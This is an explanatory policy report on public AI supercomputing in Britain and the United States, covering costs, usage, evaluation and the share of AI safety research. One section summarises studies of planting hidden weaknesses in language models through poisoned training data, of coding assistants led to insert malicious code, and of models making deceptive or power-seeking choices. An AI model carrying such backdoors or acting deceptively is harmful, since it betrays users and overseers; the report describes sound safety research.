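As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. The researcher studying safeguards might retrain a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. This takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 3.3 GPU hours at the speed assumed for Isambard-AI. Her award would cover about 3,000 such experiments, so she could vary the amount and type of training data and see when the model stops refusing dangerous requests.

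Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and many large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model uses 40 billion at a time, and a researcher gives it 100 million tokens, the budget UK AISI set for The Last Ones, to attempt a simulated cyber-attack. Assuming the GPUs reach only 10% of their full speed because running a model is inefficient, one attempt takes about 22 GPU hours. Long tasks add some work, but a Gateway award could still cover hundreds of attempts. An outside researcher with a suitable simulation could therefore test an open-weight model far more often than the ten times UK AISI ran Mythos Preview.

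Memory can be a greater obstacle than time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Isambard-AI's GPUs have 96 gigabytes of memory each, so running the model would take at least 11 of them, even to answer one question. A researcher with four ordinary GPUs couldn't load it. Each Zenith node has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, so one node could hold the whole model in its 2,304 gigabytes.

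Most published research is already this smaller-scale work. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, 49% were about running models, 36% about adapting them, and only 13% about initial training. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used.

Some questions require training a model from scratch, such as whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes the model safer. A Gateway award provides enough computing to train a model with a billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The largest AI Open Access award, 1.4 million GPU hours, is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on almost 5 trillion tokens. Either model would be far behind the most advanced ones, but the researcher would know exactly what data it was trained on.

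## What has public computing delivered for research and for oversight?

Public computing programmes have let thousands of researchers use machines that few universities could afford, and demand for these machines exceeds supply. Some of the research done on them concerns the safety of AI models, but the programmes' anniversary accounts don't show how much.

### Projects, users and demand

Every call for time on Isambard-AI in its first year was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The university gives no acceptance rate, so it is unclear how far demand exceeded supply. Academics also pay nothing for the hours, so some may apply for work that they wouldn't consider worth buying time for. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026), a presentation from the centre that runs Isambard-AI, reports that AIRR launched five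 calls in about six months, so a shortage of calls does not explain the oversubscription.

FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that the American programme, NAIRR, began with 35 projects in 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts research teams and students instead of projects.

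| Programme or machine | What it supported | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR's application portal | About 900 projects and 2,000 users | July 2025 to February 2026 | Alam |
| Isambard-AI | More than 350 projects running at the same time | January 2026 | Parallel Parliament |
| Isambard-AI | About 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users | First year, to July 2026 | University of Bristol |
| Dawn | Over 350 projects | To January 2026 | UK government |
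| NAIRR | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students | First two years | NSF |

The two project counts for Isambard-AI are compatible. Most AIRR awards last three or six months, and if 1,000 projects a year each lasted about four months, roughly 350 would be running at any time. The student figure is harder to interpret because it could include both students who used NAIRR in a single class and students who wrote a thesis with it.

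None of these counts shows how busy the machines are. Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs could supply about 47.7 million GPU hours a year. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that users have logged "millions" of GPU hours, which could mean the machine was busy most of the time or mostly idle. The portal can produce usage accounts on demand, so the government should be able to publish an exact figure easily.

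### What the researchers produced

The ten projects the university describes vary widely in size, but GPU hours are a poor measure of a project's value. Researchers in Manchester adapted an Nvidia weather model to map British air pollution in detail, using eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU hours. Their model does in minutes or less what used to take days. A Bristol team has used 180,000 GPU hours to teach models how people carry out everyday tasks, partly so that a device could prompt someone with dementia who forgets the next step.

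The largest award on the list, one million GPU hours, went to Prima Mente, a company that studies dementia. The university says the company's new model has 100 billion parameters and uses 80 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb for training compute, this would take about 33 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, far more than the award. The model may use only a few of its parameters at a time, or the 80 trillion tokens may be the data available rather than the amount used in training. The university also says the company's first model can diagnose Alzheimer's disease from a blood test, but gives no accuracy figure.

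Researchers have also used public supercomputers to train language models that outsiders can study in full. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, including its weights, training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training it required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the whole of Isambard-AI about 33 days.

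Britain's UK-LLM project, led from University College London, is building models for languages such as Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. It has used more than half a million GPU hours to study how far models memorise their training data and how far they generalise from it. Commercial models are more capable than these public models, but a researcher who finds dangerous knowledge in an open one such as Apertus can look for its origin in the training data, which companies rarely let outsiders do.

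### Would the research have happened anyway?

Without public computing programmes, some of the researchers they supported would have found computers elsewhere or answered a similar question with fewer GPUs. The best way to measure a programme's effect is therefore to compare the people it supported with similar people it turned down. The anniversary accounts from Bristol and the NSF do not include this comparison.

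The NSF planned to evaluate the NAIRR pilot in the 2026 fiscal year through interviews, document review and descriptive methods. The evaluation would examine either the lessons for a permanent programme or the early breakthroughs, in one priority topic. Interviews can show what researchers did with their computing time and where they got stuck, but they are weak evidence of what those researchers would have done without it. In Britain, DSIT's published performance indicators cover research spending, citations and broadband coverage, but not public computing.

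AIRR could measure its effect better because its Gateway route already chooses partly at random when it has too many good applications. The winners and losers of each draw should be alike on average, so later differences in their publications would be good evidence of the programme's effect. Suppose 40% of the losers and 55% of the winners publish a paper within two years (both figures are invented). Evaluators would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some losers would win a later draw, which would make the measured effect smaller, but evaluators could still compare people by the result of their first draw. The data would cost little to collect.

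### How much of the work concerns AI safety?

Two of the ten projects in the University of Bristol's account concern AI safety, as do two of the five in the NSF's. These proportions are not estimates of the overall share, because anniversary articles feature projects chosen for variety and success. A proper measure would be the percentage of GPU hours used for safety, security and evaluation research. AIRR's portal already records applications and usage, so officials would mainly have to agree on which projects to count.

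The priorities of the British schemes suggest that safety work gets a small share of the larger awards. The Gateway route invites some safety work, but for awards of up to 150,000 GPU hours, UKRI most favoured projects serving the government's five missions, which include economic growth, health and clean energy. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* named fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security as priorities.

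Safety research could fit some of these categories. Work on what happens inside a model is fundamental AI research, and a study of AI-assisted hacking could count as national security. Companies that apply through Sovereign AI, the government's fund for AI start-ups, can choose "trust & assurance" as a focus area. But safety researchers who have to present their work as something else are at a disadvantage against applicants whose subject is listed.

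UK AISI doesn't have to compete in these calls. When the UK government announced more money for Isambard-AI in 2023, it promised the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access. The institute now values the computing it has priority access to at more than £1.5 billion, but that figure covers whole machines that thousands of other people also use.

The institute may need only a small share of Isambard-AI's capacity. One per cent of the annual total is about 477,000 GPU hours. That would cover more than 20,000 attempts by an open-weight model at a simulated cyber-attack, at the 22 GPU hours per attempt estimated earlier. But most of the institute's best-known tests are of closed models, so public machines are useful to it mainly for work on open-weight models and for experiments on how training affects a model.

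### Safety studies that used public machines

UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how an attacker could plant a hidden weakness in a model by slipping malicious text into its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the attacker needs roughly the same small number of documents whatever the size of the model. The researchers used Isambard-AI and Baskerville, a publicly funded machine in Birmingham. Anthropic could presumably have supplied all the computers, so the study might have gone ahead without the public machines. But they let the institute's staff run experiments without relying entirely on Anthropic's computers.

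Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge with philanthropic funding, had fewer alternatives. It asked whether a model behaves worse if its training data contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the text about AI in their training data. They then had the models choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios.

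*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding text about well-behaved AI to the training data cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Much of the benefit remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models were far behind the most advanced ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over many steps. The team also couldn't afford to repeat the training from different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

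In its acknowledgements, Geodesic credits the Bristol centre and two other supporters with making the research possible. It trained its models on roughly 500 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as Meta used for Llama 2. Training one would therefore take about 14,000 GPU hours at the speed assumed for Isambard-AI, more than a whole Gateway award. At cloud prices of $2 to $12.50 per GPU hour, each model would have cost about $29,000 to $180,000, and the study needed several.

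A later Geodesic paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), says the work was possible "only" because UK AISI granted access to Isambard-AI. The institute can therefore give computing time to outside researchers whose work it considers useful. Safety researchers can get support this way without waiting for a call that lists their field as a priority, but the institute chooses which of them to help.

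In the United States, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into programs that otherwise looked normal. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which also uses NAIRR resources, is designed to let researchers examine the internal computations of large models. Such a facility could help many small groups that cannot run these models themselves.

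### From machine time to government expertise

Researchers need more than GPU hours to show a government what an AI system can do. They also need a salary, which AIRR awards don't cover, and help from engineers who can fix a failed job or make a program run across many GPUs. Geodesic thanked Isambard-AI's staff for troubleshooting, and a small team without such help could lose weeks of a three-month award. According to Alam, a shared helpdesk and training service for AIRR was still being developed in February 2026. NAIRR's new operations centre should give American researchers this kind of support, but its funder, the NSF, lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*.

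Researchers learn to run experiments on large models when they have money and support. The NSF has announced a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs that combine computers with training for staff and students. Some users of the hubs will acquire skills that a safety institute needs, though learning to use AI in chemistry doesn't teach someone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Their research then has to produce a method that others can use. Geodesic released its models, about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text and more than 4,000 test questions. According to the University of Bristol, OpenAI has since used the group's synthetic datasets in its experiments. This suggests that the method is useful, but only a developer can change the data used to train a closed model. The British government could recommend the method but could not check whether a company had applied it.

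Finally, the government has to hire or consult the people who have learned these skills, and there may be few of them. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 5% of Isambard-AI's 4,000 users work on AI safety, a quarter of those learn to design a good evaluation, and a fifth of that group would accept a government job. That would leave 10 possible recruits a year. The institute in the earlier example, whose technical staff stay for two years, had to replace 50 people a year.

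AI companies will hire many of the others, though the public still benefits if these people improve a company's safeguards. Some will stay at universities, where officials can consult them. Doubling the share of users who work on safety would double the number of possible recruits and cost much less than doubling the machine's size.

UK AISI avoids most of these steps when its own staff use public computing, as they did in the data-poisoning study. The people who gain the skills already work for the government and can use the results in their next test.

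### Criticisms of public computing

Much of the money goes to a few American hardware companies. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia among the programme's partners. A vice president of Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the programme, praised the results in the university's anniversary account. Renting time in the cloud would not solve the problem, because cloud companies buy many of their chips from the same manufacturers and also need to make a profit. A government can still reduce its dependence on suppliers by developing its own software. Bristol's staff have written open-source software that controls access to the machines and connects them to the application portal, and Britain could keep using it with different hardware.

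Machines also age quickly. Dawn was due to start running around the beginning of 2024, less than three years before Zenith took its place. Early replacement raises the cost of each hour of use. The earlier estimate of about £1.83 per GPU hour for Isambard-AI assumed five years of use. If the government spent the same amount but retired the machine after three years, each hour would cost about £3.05. An old machine can still run small experiments, so a government could keep it for students and for researchers who need only a few GPUs, if it doesn't cost too much to power and maintain.

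Donated credits create a different kind of dependence. The UK government has offered researchers in the Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant scheme, up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a recipient who finds a serious flaw in an Anthropic model might worry about future support. Researchers with access to a public machine may still need companies' help. Geodesic, for example, used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and to grade its models' answers. Losing such credits would do less harm to a researcher who also has some public computing time. A written promise that companies won't see results before publication would also help.

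The most obvious criticism of public machines is that they are too small, since even Isambard-AI could not train a current frontier model in a reasonable time. Ellen Zegura, acting head of the NSF's computing directorate, accepted at a public session reported by FedScoop that the NSF would be "priced out" of the most powerful systems. She wants researchers to have broad access to systems one level below, where they can test new ideas, but warned that they have to stay within "shooting distance" of the top. This is a sensible aim for safety research because a method that works on a medium-sized model may also work on a large one, but that still has to be checked, which for closed models requires the developer's cooperation.

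Industrial aims may crowd out research in the public interest. Companies backed by the Sovereign AI fund can receive up to one million GPU hours each, enough for 100 full Gateway awards, according to University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Some of these companies do valuable work, and a better treatment for dementia would benefit the public whoever developed it. But when every call is oversubscribed, giving hours to one group leaves fewer for others. The government could protect oversight research by reserving a small share of computing time for it. Two per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity would be enough for about 95 Gateway awards.

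Large machines also compete with homes and businesses for electricity. The university says Isambard-AI was built using renewable electricity and is among the world's most energy-efficient supercomputers. Efficiency reduces the power needed for each calculation, but a much larger machine still needs much more in total. If each GPU and its share of the cooling and other equipment used one kilowatt (a rough assumption), Isambard-AI would need about 5.4 megawatts, and one of the EU's planned gigafactories with 100,000 chips would need about 100 megawatts. Research computing has an advantage because most jobs can wait. A training run that saves its progress can pause for a few hours when electricity is short, whereas a company has to keep its chatbot running for customers.
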